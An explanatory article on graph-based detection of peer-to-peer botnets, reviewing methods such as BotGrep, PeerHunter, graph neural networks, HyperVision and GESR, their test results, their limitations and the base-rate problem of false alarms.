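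This answer works best when an overlay is entirely malicious or entirely lawful, but the bots in the first version of Storm shared Overnet, an existing file-sharing network, with ordinary users. Suppose 2,000 of an overlay's 10,000 members are bots, and the blacklist contains 10% of the bots and 1% of the others. A sample of 1,000 members would again contain nearly 30 listed machines. An analyst who labelled the whole overlay a botnet would wrongly accuse the 8,000 ordinary users.

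As with shared servers, the result depends on the comparison group. People who download files from strangers may have more infections than average, so the analyst should compare the overlay with other file-sharing networks. With a large enough sample, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

Operators still hide in lawful overlays. KadNap mixes with BitTorrent traffic, and CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes malware that looks up its configuration on BitTorrent's network. Many lawful users belong to the same network, so its shape can't identify the bots. The type of device can help, because contact with public BitTorrent trackers, the servers that help file sharers find one another, is more suspicious from a router than from a student's laptop. Lumen advises owners of office and home routers to check whether the devices contact these trackers.

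### Adding the behaviour of each connection

BotGrep's random walk treats all links alike. It may enter an infected computer through a connection from another bot and leave through one created by the owner's web browsing. *Botyacc* (Nagaraja, 2014) keeps the walk on similar connections by combining the shape of the graph with the behaviour of its flows.

Botyacc first turns the graph inside out, so that each flow becomes a node. It links two flows if they share a machine and have similar measurements, such as duration, packet counts and timing. The weight of the link is

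Wᵢⱼ = e^(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖ / t)

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two flows' lists of measurements, ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖ is the distance between them and t sets how quickly the weight falls. Flows beyond a maximum distance get no link. With the values in the experiments, every link has a weight above 0.95, so the cut-off matters much more than the exact weight.

If a bot exchanges small messages with five peers while the computer's owner watches a video, the five control flows are likely to be linked to each other but not to the video flow. Botyacc then reduces the measurements to a smaller set of combined features and divides the new graph wherever few links join two dense groups. It starts its search from flows recorded from known malware.

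Nagaraja tested Botyacc on real malware. He ran peer-to-peer versions of Zeus, Spyeye and Miner on 25 servers, with 70 copies of a program on each server at a time, and let them communicate with other bots on the internet. He combined their traffic with a month of records from a university gateway in 2012. In weekly tests, Botyacc detected between 95% and nearly 100% of the malicious flows, and its false-positive rate stayed below 0.1%. But malicious flows were rare, so precision fell to about 78% in the worst weeks.

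The malware and the ordinary traffic came from different machines, and the measurements included packet-header details that can vary between operating systems and network routes. Some of Botyacc's success may therefore come from recognising the test servers.

Botyacc addresses one weakness of BotGrep. In BotGrep's graph, a shared address appears as a single hub, which can hide the overlay behind it. Botyacc compares individual flows, which remain distinct even when they share an address, but the number of comparisons rises steeply. In a separate test with artificial overlays in CAIDA traffic, Botyacc found at least 98.9% of bots after Nagaraja randomly discarded 45% of all flows.

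The behavioural evidence can separate a botnet from a file-sharing network if their connections look different. It also helps show that the network is harmful, because the analyst knows that the starting flows came from malware. But a new botnet may have no known sample to start from. Bots that use a lawful program's protocol, as the first Storm bots did, may also produce flows much like those of the program's ordinary users. Nagaraja didn't test either case.

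*BotSpot* (2015) focuses on speed instead. Its running time grows linearly with traffic volume, which matters on backbone links, and it worked well with only a partial view of the network in tests on a provider's traffic. It still looks for structured overlays by their communication patterns, so an analyst would need other evidence to tell a botnet from a file-sharing network.

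## Machines that share unusual contacts

BotGrep needs records of links between bots, but a company's gateway may not record any between infected computers inside the company. Two office computers in the same peer-to-peer botnet may each exchange messages only with bots elsewhere on the internet. The gateway does record which outside addresses each computer contacts, so if both contact the same obscure address, an analyst can still link them.

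### How many peers two bots share

Suppose each bot contacts d peers and picks them at random from N. A given peer is on one bot's list with probability d/N, so it is on both lists with probability (d/N)². Over all N peers, the expected number on both lists is

N × (d/N)² = d²/N

Each of the second bot's d choices misses the first bot's list with probability of about 1 − d/N. The chance that the two bots share at least one peer is therefore

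P ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)^d ≈ 1 − e^(−d²/N)

| Peers to choose from (N) | Contacts per bot (d) | Expected shared peers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 50,000 | 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

In the second row, each bot contacts only 1% of the network, but the two will probably have a peer in common. *Friends of An Enemy* (Coskun, Dietrich and Memon, 2010) derives the same formula and compares the effect to the birthday paradox, the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. Two ordinary computers that each contacted 100 random addresses a day out of 10 million would share one about once every three years.

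Real bots don't choose peers evenly, because some are online more often or easier to reach, and this increases the overlap. If each bot picks 50 of its 100 contacts from 1,000 peers that are always online and 50 from the other 9,000, the expected overlap is 50²/1,000 + 50²/9,000, or about 2.8 peers, compared with one if they chose evenly. Choosing evenly therefore leaves the analyst the least overlap to detect, as long as the bots choose independently.

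N should also count only the peers that a bot can reach. In the Sality network that Rossow and colleagues monitored, two bots with 100 random contacts each would share about 0.01 peers on average if they chose from every recorded address, but 1.2 if they chose only from the 8,244 that answered.

Coskun and colleagues measured the overlap by running pairs of bots in a laboratory for three days. On the first day, the two Storm bots contacted an average of 5,180 addresses each and had 2,861 in common. Bots choosing peers at random would overlap that much only if they had about 9,400 to choose from. The two Nugache bots contacted about 50 addresses a day and shared just one address, on one of the three days.

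### Starting from one known bot

Administrators often discover a single infected computer, for instance because it sends spam. The method of Coskun and colleagues uses that computer to find other members of the same botnet that haven't done anything suspicious yet. It needs only the gateway's flow records:

1. Keep the outside addresses that fewer than k inside machines contacted during the day. The main tests used k = 5.
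2. Draw a mutual-contact graph, with a node for each inside machine and an edge between any two that share at least one of these addresses. The weight of the edge is the number they share.
3. Place a quantity of imaginary dye on the known bot and let it flow along the edges.
4. Repeat the flow five times, adding more dye to the known bot each time, and report the machines that end up with more than a set amount.

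The share of dye that flows from machine j to machine i is proportional to

Eᵢⱼ / Dᵢ^β

where Eᵢⱼ is the number of contacts they share, Dᵢ is the number of neighbours that machine i has in the graph, and β was 2 in the main tests. For example, the known bot might share three contacts with each of two machines, one with two neighbours and one with six. The values are 3/4 and 3/36, so 90% of the dye goes to the machine with two neighbours. A machine that shares contacts with many others probably does so because of some other program.

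Dye can also reach a bot that shares no contacts with the known one. If the known bot A shares a peer with B, and B shares a different peer with C, dye passes from A through B to C.

To test the method, the researchers recorded a weekday's traffic from 2,128 addresses at the Polytechnic Institute of NYU. They added the contacts of real Nugache bots, which a crawler had collected by requesting lists of recent peers from the bots. On average, 34% of pairs of these bots shared at least one contact. The researchers repeated the test 100 times with different bots and host machines.

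With 17 bots in the network, the method reported an average of 35 machines, 11 of them bots. That is a precision of 31%, too low to justify disconnecting every machine on the list, but an administrator would have 35 machines to inspect instead of more than 2,000. The indirect links helped, because a known bot would share a contact with only about five of the other 16.

The method worked better when there were more bots. In a random graph with m nodes, most nodes are likely to be connected once the chance of a link between any two exceeds about ln(m)/m. This threshold is 32% for 5 bots, close to the measured 34%, but only 17% for 17 bots.

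### PeerHunter

*PeerHunter* (Zhuang and Chang, 2017) describes a system that works without a known bot, which is not always available. It first finds the machines that use any peer-to-peer program, harmless or not, and then looks among them for groups with unusually similar contacts.

To find peer-to-peer machines, PeerHunter groups each machine's flows by protocol and average bytes per packet in each direction. It then counts how many different networks each group reaches, treating addresses with the same first half as one network. Peer-to-peer programs send many similar messages to peers scattered across the internet, so PeerHunter marks a machine as peer-to-peer if any of its groups reaches at least 50 networks.

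PeerHunter then builds a mutual-contact graph of these machines, using only their peer-to-peer flows. The weight of an edge is the number of contacts that two machines share, divided by the number of different contacts they have between them. Two machines with 100 contacts each and 50 in common have a ratio of 50/150, or 33%. PeerHunter draws an edge only if the ratio exceeds about 3% and the machines share at least one type of flow.

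Zhuang and Chang measured the overlap for four file-sharing programs and five botnets over 24 hours:

| Program | Average contacts shared by a pair | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| eMule (file sharing) | 3,380 | 3.7% |
| FrostWire (file sharing) | 7,134 | 4.5% |
| uTorrent (file sharing) | 13,888 | 3.5% |
| Vuze (file sharing) | 18,850 | 7.9% |
| Storm (botnet) | 14,684 | 30.2% |
| Waledac (botnet) | 7,099 | 37.0% |
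| Sality (botnet) | 72,495 | 53.2% |
| Kelihos (botnet) | 310 | 98.2% |
| ZeroAccess (botnet) | 254 | 100.0% |

The ratio clearly separates the botnets from the lawful programs, but the number of shared contacts doesn't, because file-sharing users have so many contacts that some overlap by chance. According to Zhuang and Chang, the ratios differ because people look for different files and so reach different peers, while bots look for the same commands.

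Bots in these botnets share far more contacts than they would if they chose peers at random. Two bots that each picked 300 of 10,000 peers at random would share, on average, 9 of their 591 different contacts, or 1.5%. That is lower than the ratio for any of the file-sharing programs. To reach 25% by random choice, each bot would have to contact 40% of all the peers. PeerHunter therefore works only on botnets whose members contact a large share of a small pool of peers or strongly prefer the same peers.

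Part of the overlap may come from how the researchers collected the data. They infected machines with samples of Sality, Kelihos and ZeroAccess themselves, so the bots may have started with the same built-in list of peers. The eight ZeroAccess bots contacted only 277 different addresses between them. Bots that had joined at different times might have had less in common.

### Dividing the graph by modularity

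PeerHunter next uses community detection to divide the mutual-contact graph into groups. It looks for the division with the highest modularity, which *Modularity and community structure in networks* describes as the number of links inside groups minus the number expected by chance, up to a constant factor. The formula is

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [ Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m ] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between machines i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of machine i's links, and m is the total weight of all links. The last factor is 1 if the two machines are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the link weight expected between i and j if the links were random but each machine kept its total link weight.

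For example, machines A, B and C might all be linked to one another, and D, E and F might be too, with one more link between C and D. If all seven links have a weight of 1, each group of three contains 3/7 of the links and half of the 14 link ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (1/2)², or about 0.18, to Q.

| Division | Modularity |
|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 0.36 |
| AB and CDEF | 0.12 |
| All six together | 0 |
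| Every machine alone | −0.17 |

Checking every possible division of a large graph would take far too long, so PeerHunter uses the Louvain method. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced this method. The method starts with every node in its own group and moves each node into the neighbouring group that raises Q the most, until no move raises Q. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

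Blondel and colleagues tested the method on six months of calls between 2.6 million Belgian mobile phone customers. Using only the number of calls between each pair of customers, it found 36 groups with more than 10,000 members. In all but one, more than 85% of the members spoke the same language. The method had found real groups without any data on language, but nobody was directing their members.

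A high modularity doesn't always mean that the groups are real. *Comparing community structure identification* notes that a random network with 128 nodes and 1,024 links can be divided into groups with a modularity of 0.208. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in a retrospective also called *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, list this as a limitation, along with a tendency to favour groups of a certain size.

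The 2008 paper illustrates the size problem with a ring of thirty groups, each made of five fully linked nodes, with a single link between neighbouring groups. Treating each group separately gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging them in pairs gives 0.888, so the Louvain method ends by merging them. It could likewise merge two small botnets, or a botnet and a group of innocent machines.

### Testing each community

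PeerHunter therefore tests each group on two averages. The contact ratio, averaged over all pairs of machines in the group, must be at least 25%. The number of different networks a machine contacts, divided by the number of different addresses it contacts, must average at least 6.25% across the group. In groups that pass, PeerHunter looks for sets of three or more machines in which every pair is linked, and reports those machines as bots.

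An earlier version of the system grouped all 5,000 machines in a network without first picking out the peer-to-peer users. In experiments with 16 Storm and Waledac bots, the bots made up only 20 to 43% of the groups they were in when the graph used exact addresses. Once the system applied the later tests, precision averaged about 97% across all the experiments with exact addresses.

For the published version, Zhuang and Chang built 24 test networks of 10,000 machines from a day of traffic on a Japanese research network's link to its internet provider in December 2014. They added to each network the same 37 bots from the five botnets and 60 machines running the four file-sharing programs. PeerHunter narrowed the 10,000 machines to these 97, then found all 37 bots with no false positives.

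The result depends on the minimum contact ratio. These are the figures when the requirement for different networks is at its loosest:

| Minimum average contact ratio | Bots found, out of 37 | File-sharing machines wrongly flagged, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3% | 37 | 60 |
| 6 to 25% | 37 | 0 |
| 50% | 21 | 0 |

The contact ratio alone separated the bots from the file-sharing machines. A minimum of 50% is too high for Storm and Waledac, which account for the 16 missing bots. The researchers chose the limits using the same test networks they used for the final result. All 24 networks also contained the same bot recordings, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how PeerHunter would do on a sixth botnet.

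### Popular addresses and innocent groups

Both methods have to discount popular servers. PeerHunter mostly avoids them by keeping only peer-to-peer flows. Coskun and colleagues ignore any address that k or more machines inside the network contacted. This rule can hide a botnet, because it also discards any peer that k or more bots contacted. With k = 3, the method found a smaller share of the bots when there were many of them. The researchers suggest dividing a large network into parts and analyzing each one separately.

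Removing popular addresses still leaves innocent machines with contacts in common. At the university, 11 DNS servers shared so many outside contacts that the researchers had to remove their edges by hand. The other machines also formed much tighter groups than a random graph would. Coskun and colleagues suggest that these groups could be users of the same peer-to-peer program or people visiting similar websites.

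Without a known bot, PeerHunter has no direct evidence of harm. It assumes that lawful users have different contacts because they want different things. That assumption is reasonable for file sharing, but a lawful program that gives every user the same short list of peers could produce ratios as high as a botnet's. The tests didn't include such a program.

Outside evidence can help settle such cases. *Enhanced PeerHunter*, a later version, flagged 47 machines in apparent error when one of its limits was loosened. Nine of these were not known to run lawful peer-to-peer programs. Four of those nine were on a blacklist of spam senders, so they were probably infected.

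### Bots that hide their shared contacts

A bot can escape PeerHunter if its host machine also runs a file-sharing program. Two ZeroAccess bots share about 254 contacts and have almost no others, so their ratio of shared to total contacts is 100%. Two eMule users have about 91,000 different contacts between them, of which they share 3,380. If the same two machines run both programs, the ratio is about 4%, far below PeerHunter's threshold of 25%.

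In a test where every bot shared a machine with a file-sharing program, the original PeerHunter found only 23.9% of the bots, and none from ZeroAccess, Waledac or Kelihos. *Enhanced PeerHunter* instead gives each group of similar flows its own node in the graph, so it can compare ZeroAccess traffic with ZeroAccess traffic even on machines with heavy eMule traffic. It again found all 37 bots with no false positives.

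Bots can also lower the ratio by contacting extra peers at random. If two bots have 100 contacts each and share 50, adding 100 random contacts to each reduces the ratio from 33% to about 14%. According to *Enhanced PeerHunter*, a Storm bot would need 39,664 extra contacts to escape detection completely, which would make it conspicuous. A ZeroAccess bot would need only 4,528, about a tenth of the number of peers that an eMule user contacts in a day. That seems fairly easy to hide on a network where file sharing is common. Adding contacts would be less effective against the method of Coskun and colleagues, which counts shared contacts instead of calculating a ratio, because the two bots in the example would still share at least 50.

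A more thorough approach would be to stop bots in the same network from choosing the same peers. The bots would have to coordinate their choices, and Coskun and colleagues point out that the messages they exchanged to do this could reveal them. An operator can also divide the contacts centrally. The Hacker News' *KadNap Malware Infects 14,000+ Edge Devices to Power Stealth Proxy Botnet* (2026) reports that not every KadNap device communicates with every control server, apparently because the operators sort devices by type and model. Two infected routers of different models may therefore share fewer contacts than two of the same model.

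### Too few or too many bots in view

Neither method can link a bot to others if the observer can see only that bot. Coskun and colleagues' method requires at least one other bot besides the known one, and PeerHunter requires three in total because of its final test. This is a serious limitation for botnets of home routers. A household usually has one router, so its traffic can't show a shared contact, but the household's internet provider may see thousands of infected routers.

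Detection can also be harder when too many bots are inside one network, because they may use each other as peers, and a monitor at the gateway doesn't see those connections. *Enhanced PeerHunter* suggests placing several monitors inside the network, each covering one part. But a botnet operator who knew where the monitors were could tell each bot to communicate mainly with others in its own part.

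Organisations with too few bots to detect on their own can combine their records. If ten companies have one infected computer each, no single company can find a shared contact, but together they have 45 pairs to compare. If each bot contacts 100 random peers out of 10,000, about 28 of those pairs would share at least one. Pooling also makes it harder for an operator to keep bots from sharing contacts, because the operator can't know which organisations will cooperate. The companies might not want to reveal everyone their employees communicate with, so Coskun and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that find shared contacts without revealing the rest of the data.

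## Graph patterns learned by machine

BotGrep searches for fast mixing, and PeerHunter searches for a high share of common contacts. Their designers chose these patterns in advance, and a botnet with a different structure may match neither. Machine learning leaves more of the choice to a program, which learns from data how bots' positions in the communication graph differ from those of other machines. In the simplest version, a person still chooses what to measure and an algorithm combines the measurements.

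### Seven measurements for each machine

Suppose machines A, B and C all exchange traffic with one another, and D exchanges traffic only with C. These are some common measurements of each machine's position:

| Machine | Contacts | Clustering coefficient | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| C | 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

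The clustering coefficient is the share of a machine's pairs of contacts that are also in contact with each other. C's contacts form three pairs, and only A and B are linked. Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other machines that run through a given machine. For C, these are the paths from A to D and from B to D. Eigenvector centrality gives each machine a score proportional to the sum of its contacts' scores, so a link to a well-connected machine counts for more.

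In *Botnet detection using graph-based feature clustering* (2017), Chowdhury, Khanzadeh and colleagues used the last three measurements, plus the numbers of incoming contacts, outgoing contacts, packets received and packets sent. They applied these measurements to CTU-13, a set of 13 recordings that the Czech Technical University made in 2011. The university infected virtual machines with real malware on a network with ordinary traffic. Nine of the recordings contain one bot each, and the others contain three or ten.

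A self-organizing map grouped the nodes of each recording by similar measurements into a grid of 25 clusters. The largest cluster always held at least 96.8% of the nodes and contained no bots. In 12 of the 13 recordings, the researchers found every bot after searching fewer than 600 nodes (less than 0.2% of the total). In the other recording, they found the third bot only after searching all 1,330 nodes outside the largest cluster.

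These counts depend on the analyst knowing how many bots there are, and so when to stop. Otherwise, the analyst would have to check every node outside the largest cluster, between 784 and 2,443 per recording, to find at most ten bots.

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled bots from one recording and tested it on others. Trained on either of two ten-bot recordings, it found only 1 of 15 bots, the same one both times. The bots differed too much from one recording to the next, with outgoing contacts ranging from 3 to 11,571. Looking for unusual machines worked across all the recordings, but most unusual machines weren't bots.

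### Message passing on four machines

A graph neural network gives every node the same starting value, and neighbouring nodes then exchange values over several rounds. Differences between nodes therefore come only from the shape of the graph, and the network doesn't need a list of measurements.

In the version that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Botnet Detection with Graph Neural Networks*, adapted to botnets, each node divides what it sends by its number of neighbours. Without the learned parts, the four machines above would exchange these values:

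| Machine | Start | Received in round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 from B, 1/3 from C | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 from A, 1/3 from C | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 from A, 1/2 from B, 1 from D | 2 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 from C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

This is the same calculation as a random walk, which is why Zhou and colleagues chose it for finding fast-mixing overlays. The neural network extends it by giving each node a list of 32 numbers instead of one and transforming the lists in every round:

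hᵢ′ = σ( hᵢU + σ( Σⱼ hⱼW / dⱼ ) )

Here hᵢ is node i's list, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and dⱼ is the number of neighbours that j has. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. U and W are tables of weights, and each round has its own pair. After the last round, another set of weights turns each node's list into a probability that the node is a bot.

The weights start out random. During training, the program compares its answers with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Each layer brings in information from one link further away, so a network with 12 layers can use information from up to 12 links away from each node.

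### Overlays hidden in backbone traffic

Zhou and colleagues trained a 12-layer neural network on graphs with known bots. To make each graph, they took background traffic that CAIDA recorded on backbone links in 2018, picked nodes at random and added the links of a botnet between them. Each graph had about 144,000 nodes. For every type of botnet, they made 960 graphs and used 768 for training, 96 for validation and 96 for testing.

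Four of the six botnet types were artificial overlays from the BotGrep tests. The other two came from real malware in the CTU-13 recordings, one with central control and one peer-to-peer. For comparison, the researchers trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on how many contacts each node and its neighbours had.

| Botnet | Detected by logistic regression | Detected by neural network | Neural network's false-positive rate |
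|---|---|---|---|
| de Bruijn, 10,000 bots | 93.0% | 99.9% | 0.00% |
| Kademlia, 10,000 bots | 19.6% | 98.7% | 0.03% |
| Chord, 10,000 bots | 16.2% | 98.7% | 0.02% |
| LEET-Chord, 10,000 bots | 24.4% | 99.1% | 0.01% |
| Real, central control | 3.2% | 99.0% | 0.01% |
| Real, peer-to-peer | 1.0% | 99.5% | 0.01% |

BotGrep had detected similar shares of the artificial botnets with somewhat more false positives, but it was tested on a different background graph. The neural network also found about 98% or more of the bots when there were only 100. With 100 Kademlia bots, its false-positive rate was 0.02%, or about 29 nodes, so roughly 77% of the nodes it flagged were bots.

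Most of the artificial overlays needed at least six layers for reliable detection. The De Bruijn overlay needed only two or three, because its bots are fewer than four links apart on average. For the real botnets, a two-layer network found almost nothing, but detection rose sharply with a third layer and hardly improved after that.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this jump to the attack traffic in the real recordings. Many bots attack the same victim, which creates a star that a neural network can detect within a few links. The results for real malware may therefore depend more on attack traffic than on control traffic. Each of these graphs also has about 3,000 nodes labelled as botnet, although all 13 CTU-13 recordings together contain only 35 infected machines. Most of the 3,000 are probably machines that the bots contacted or attacked.

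The neural network was also trained on hundreds of examples of each overlay design, so the tests don't show whether it would detect a new design. The tests also don't include a lawful file-sharing network built like Kademlia. The neural network presumably couldn't distinguish one from a botnet, just as BotGrep couldn't.

### Showing which links mattered

BotGrep's designers could tell which property of a group had triggered an alarm. This is harder with a neural network, whose output depends on thousands of weights, and an analyst who receives only a probability has little to investigate. *XG-BoT* (Lo, Kulatilleke and colleagues, 2022) added two ways to highlight the links that led to a classification.

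GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the neural network's answer. A saliency map measures, for each link around the node, how much the answer changes when that link's weight changes slightly. If most of the influence comes from links to three other suspected bots, the analyst knows which connections to examine first.

Lo and colleagues illustrated the methods on eight nodes, covering correct verdicts, missed bots and false alarms. They didn't test whether the highlighted links helped analysts catch errors. The dataset had replaced addresses with numbers, so nobody could check the highlighted links against the real machines. A highlighted link influenced the model, but it may reflect either a real control connection or an accident of the training data.

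XG-BoT also changed the neural network to reduce a problem called over-smoothing. After many rounds, the values in the four-machine example depend only on the number of contacts, and all other information about the graph is lost. This limits how many layers are useful, so XG-BoT adds each node's earlier numbers back in at every layer. The two real botnets left little room for improvement. Detection rose from 99.0% to 99.4% on one and from 99.5% to 99.7% on the other, though false positives for the peer-to-peer botnet rose from 0.01% to 0.02%.

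*BotGM* (Lagraa, François and colleagues, 2017) instead builds small graphs that a person can read, one for each pair of addresses. Each node is a combination of ports that the pair used, and arrows show which combination followed which. For example, four connections that use port combinations p, q, p and r in turn become three nodes with arrows from p to q, q to p and p to r. BotGM counts how many nodes and arrows it would have to add, remove or relabel to turn one graph into another, and flags graphs that are unusually far from the rest by this count. Each flagged graph identifies two addresses and shows the order of their connections.

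### How HyperVision builds its graph

Zhou's network and XG-BoT both learn from labelled bots. *Detecting Unknown Encrypted Malicious Traffic in Real Time* (Fu, Li and Xu, 2023) describes HyperVision, a system for fast links that looks for unusual interactions without training on labelled bots. HyperVision needs a copy of the traffic from a router because it uses the length and timing of individual packets, which flow records leave out.

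The main difficulty is size, because a graph with an edge for every connection on a backbone link would soon be too large to analyze. But in a sample of Japanese backbone traffic, 2.4% of the flows carried 93.7% of the packets. HyperVision therefore treats short and long flows differently, with the dividing line at 15 packets.

Many short flows are nearly identical. An attacker who tries 200 passwords on a server, for example, may create 200 short flows with the same sequence of packets. When at least 20 short flows share a protocol and a source or destination, HyperVision merges them into one edge and keeps a single packet sequence for the group. In the sample, merging removed 94% of the nodes and 94% of the edges.

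HyperVision gives each long flow its own edge, but stores distributions instead of the full list of packets. It sorts packet lengths into 10-byte intervals and the gaps between packets into 1-millisecond intervals, then counts the packets in each. Most packets in a long flow are alike, so an average of 11 intervals was enough for the lengths and 121 for the gaps.

### How HyperVision finds unusual traffic

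HyperVision then narrows the graph down in four steps:

1. It splits the graph into components, which are parts with no links between them, and compares their numbers of flows and bytes. Only the most unusual 1% or so go on to the next step, and the system treats the rest as harmless.
2. It groups similar edges, using features such as the numbers of contacts at each end, and lets one edge represent each group.
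3. It picks the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. In the four-machine example, A and C would be enough.
4. It clusters the edges at each of these nodes and gives every edge a score.

With the recommended settings, the score is

0.1 × distance − 0.5 × duration + 1.7 × log₂(flows + 1)

The distance is how far the edge's features lie from those of the nearest cluster, the duration is the time its group of similar edges spans, and the last term grows with the number of flows. HyperVision raises an alarm if the score exceeds 10. The last term alone reaches 10 at about 60 flows, so a brief burst of similar connections can trigger an alarm.

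The longer a pattern lasts, the lower its score, because Fu and colleagues expect long-lasting patterns to be harmless. The scoring therefore works better for detecting attacks that arrive in bursts than quiet control channels, where a bot may contact its server at the same interval for months.

### Tests on 92 datasets

Fu and colleagues created 80 new datasets by running or replaying attacks alongside backbone traffic from the first half of 2020, and added 12 existing ones. They measured accuracy with AUC and F1. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R), and is high only if both are high.

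| Attack traffic in the new datasets | AUC | F1 | Best average F1 among five other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional scans and floods | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.819 |
| Encrypted floods and password guessing | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.651 |
| Encrypted web attacks and spam | 0.985 | 0.957 | 0.572 |
| Malware, including botnets | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.628 |

In 44 of the 80 new datasets, none of the detectors compared with HyperVision had an F1 above 0.80. When attackers added harmless traffic to disguise their activity, HyperVision's F1 fell by at most 4.3%. The malware tests included the peer-to-peer botnet Sality, whose many short encrypted flows HyperVision merged into a few conspicuous graph edges.

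The new recordings lasted 45 seconds each, with attack traffic only in the last 11 seconds or so, so they can't show how HyperVision handles a bot that checks in every 40 minutes, as Sality's bots did with their peers. HyperVision also had an F1 above 0.95 on existing recordings of six to eight hours, but those contained several attacks, not just quiet control traffic. Although HyperVision doesn't train on labelled attacks, Fu and colleagues used a quarter of the datasets at a time to choose its settings. They report that other thresholds reduced accuracy by at most 5.2%.

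HyperVision analyzed at least 80.6 gigabits of traffic a second once it was running steadily, with an average detection delay of 0.83 seconds. Building the graph was slower, at about 28 gigabits a second, and added roughly another second to the delay. The graph for 2.82 terabytes of traffic used 1.78 gigabytes of memory.

### Retests on other networks

HyperVision did much worse when other researchers tested it. *FlowXpert* (2025) reports that on traffic from internet-connected devices, HyperVision recognised 77.7% of malicious traffic but only 57.7% of normal traffic, wrongly flagging the other 42%. The FlowXpert system, which adds information about the source machine to a few flow features instead of building a graph, recognised 96.1% of the malicious traffic.

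*MalMoE* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.70 for HyperVision across five datasets, even with an alarm threshold chosen to suit the test data. The datasets contained flow records, so HyperVision lacked the packet details it was designed to use. The share of malicious flows ranged from 5% to 99.7% across the datasets, and a detector that looks for unusual traffic can hardly succeed when most of the traffic is an attack. The retest shows that the original results don't carry over to ordinary flow records, but it is weak evidence of how HyperVision performs on a backbone link with full packet data.

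Tan and colleagues focused mainly on how graphs change over time. In a week of traffic from a backbone operator in April 2025, the number of flows in a 30-second window was up to four times as high in the afternoon as in the early morning, and the average packet size varied threefold. A detector that has learned what a normal graph looks like in the afternoon may therefore misjudge one from the early morning.

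Dropping edges from the test graphs and shifting the flow statistics lowered the F1 score of E-GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that classifies flows, from 0.92 to 0.63. HyperVision's score fell less, from 0.70 to 0.63.

MalMoE combines two small models. One describes each machine by the average traffic of its connections, which stays fairly stable when the number of connections changes. The other uses the number of connections, which stays stable when packet sizes change. A third model uses the whole graph to select which of the two to use for each flow. In its developers' tests on the altered graphs, MalMoE's F1 was at least 31 percentage points higher than that of any other system tested.

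The gain was smaller on real traffic. Tan and colleagues trained MalMoE and E-GraphSAGE on two and a half minutes of afternoon traffic and tested them over the next 48 hours. At 3 a.m. on the two nights, E-GraphSAGE scored 0.83 and 0.84, and MalMoE scored 0.89 and 0.93. An automatic tool supplied the labels, so these scores measure agreement with that tool.

In the MalMoE experiments, Tan and colleagues also found that detection worked best when the network used only a machine's direct contacts. Adding information from two to four links away made detection much worse when the size of the graph changed. Zhou and colleagues had found that deeper networks worked better, but they were looking for links among bots in a graph without traffic measurements. Tan and colleagues were classifying single flows, most of which ran directly from an attacker to a target. More layers help when the evidence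 lies several links away, but they also give the network more background traffic to memorize.

### Learning only from harmless traffic

The classifier that Chowdhury and colleagues trained on one botnet failed on others, and labelled attacks are scarce. *GESR* (Xu, Zhang and Ma, 2026) avoids both problems by training a graph neural network only on harmless traffic. During training, GESR hides the number of connections, bytes and packets on some edges, along with the type of destination port (web, DNS or other), and learns to predict them from the surrounding graph. In use, it flags the machines whose connections differ most from its predictions. If most of a computer's traffic looks typical of an office machine but one connection carries far more data than GESR predicts, that connection raises the computer's anomaly score.

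Xu and colleagues tested GESR on CTU-13 and on CICIDS2017, another widely used set of recorded attacks:

| Dataset | AUC | Detected at a 5% false-positive rate | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 0.98 | 96% | 3% |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.98 | 86% | 45% |

The AUC is almost the same for both datasets, but the results differ greatly at low false-positive rates. On CTU-13, the best of the five other methods found only 4% of the malicious machines at a false-positive rate of 1%. Combining the scores of a machine's connections in a different way raised GESR's detection rate to 13%.

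GESR scores the machines in CTU-13 every 30 seconds, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms per window among 10,000 harmless machines. GESR supports the idea that an analyst can find unfamiliar attacks without labelled examples, but on CTU-13, like the 2017 study, it produces a long list of unusual machines, few of them bots. Xu and colleagues also warn that GESR may miss bots that check in very slowly, because it keeps no information from one window to the next.

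## False alarms, partial views and unrealistic tests

Infected machines are rare on most networks, so a false-positive rate of even 1% can leave an analyst with a long list of machines and hardly any bots among them, as the GESR results showed. Most methods for finding bots face this problem.

### When bots are rare

Suppose a provider's customers have a million computers, 100 of them bots. A detector that finds 99% of the bots and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent computers raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision is 99/1,099, or 9%. In general,

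precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of machines that are bots, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. With p at 1 in 10,000 and D at 99%, the results for different false-positive rates are:

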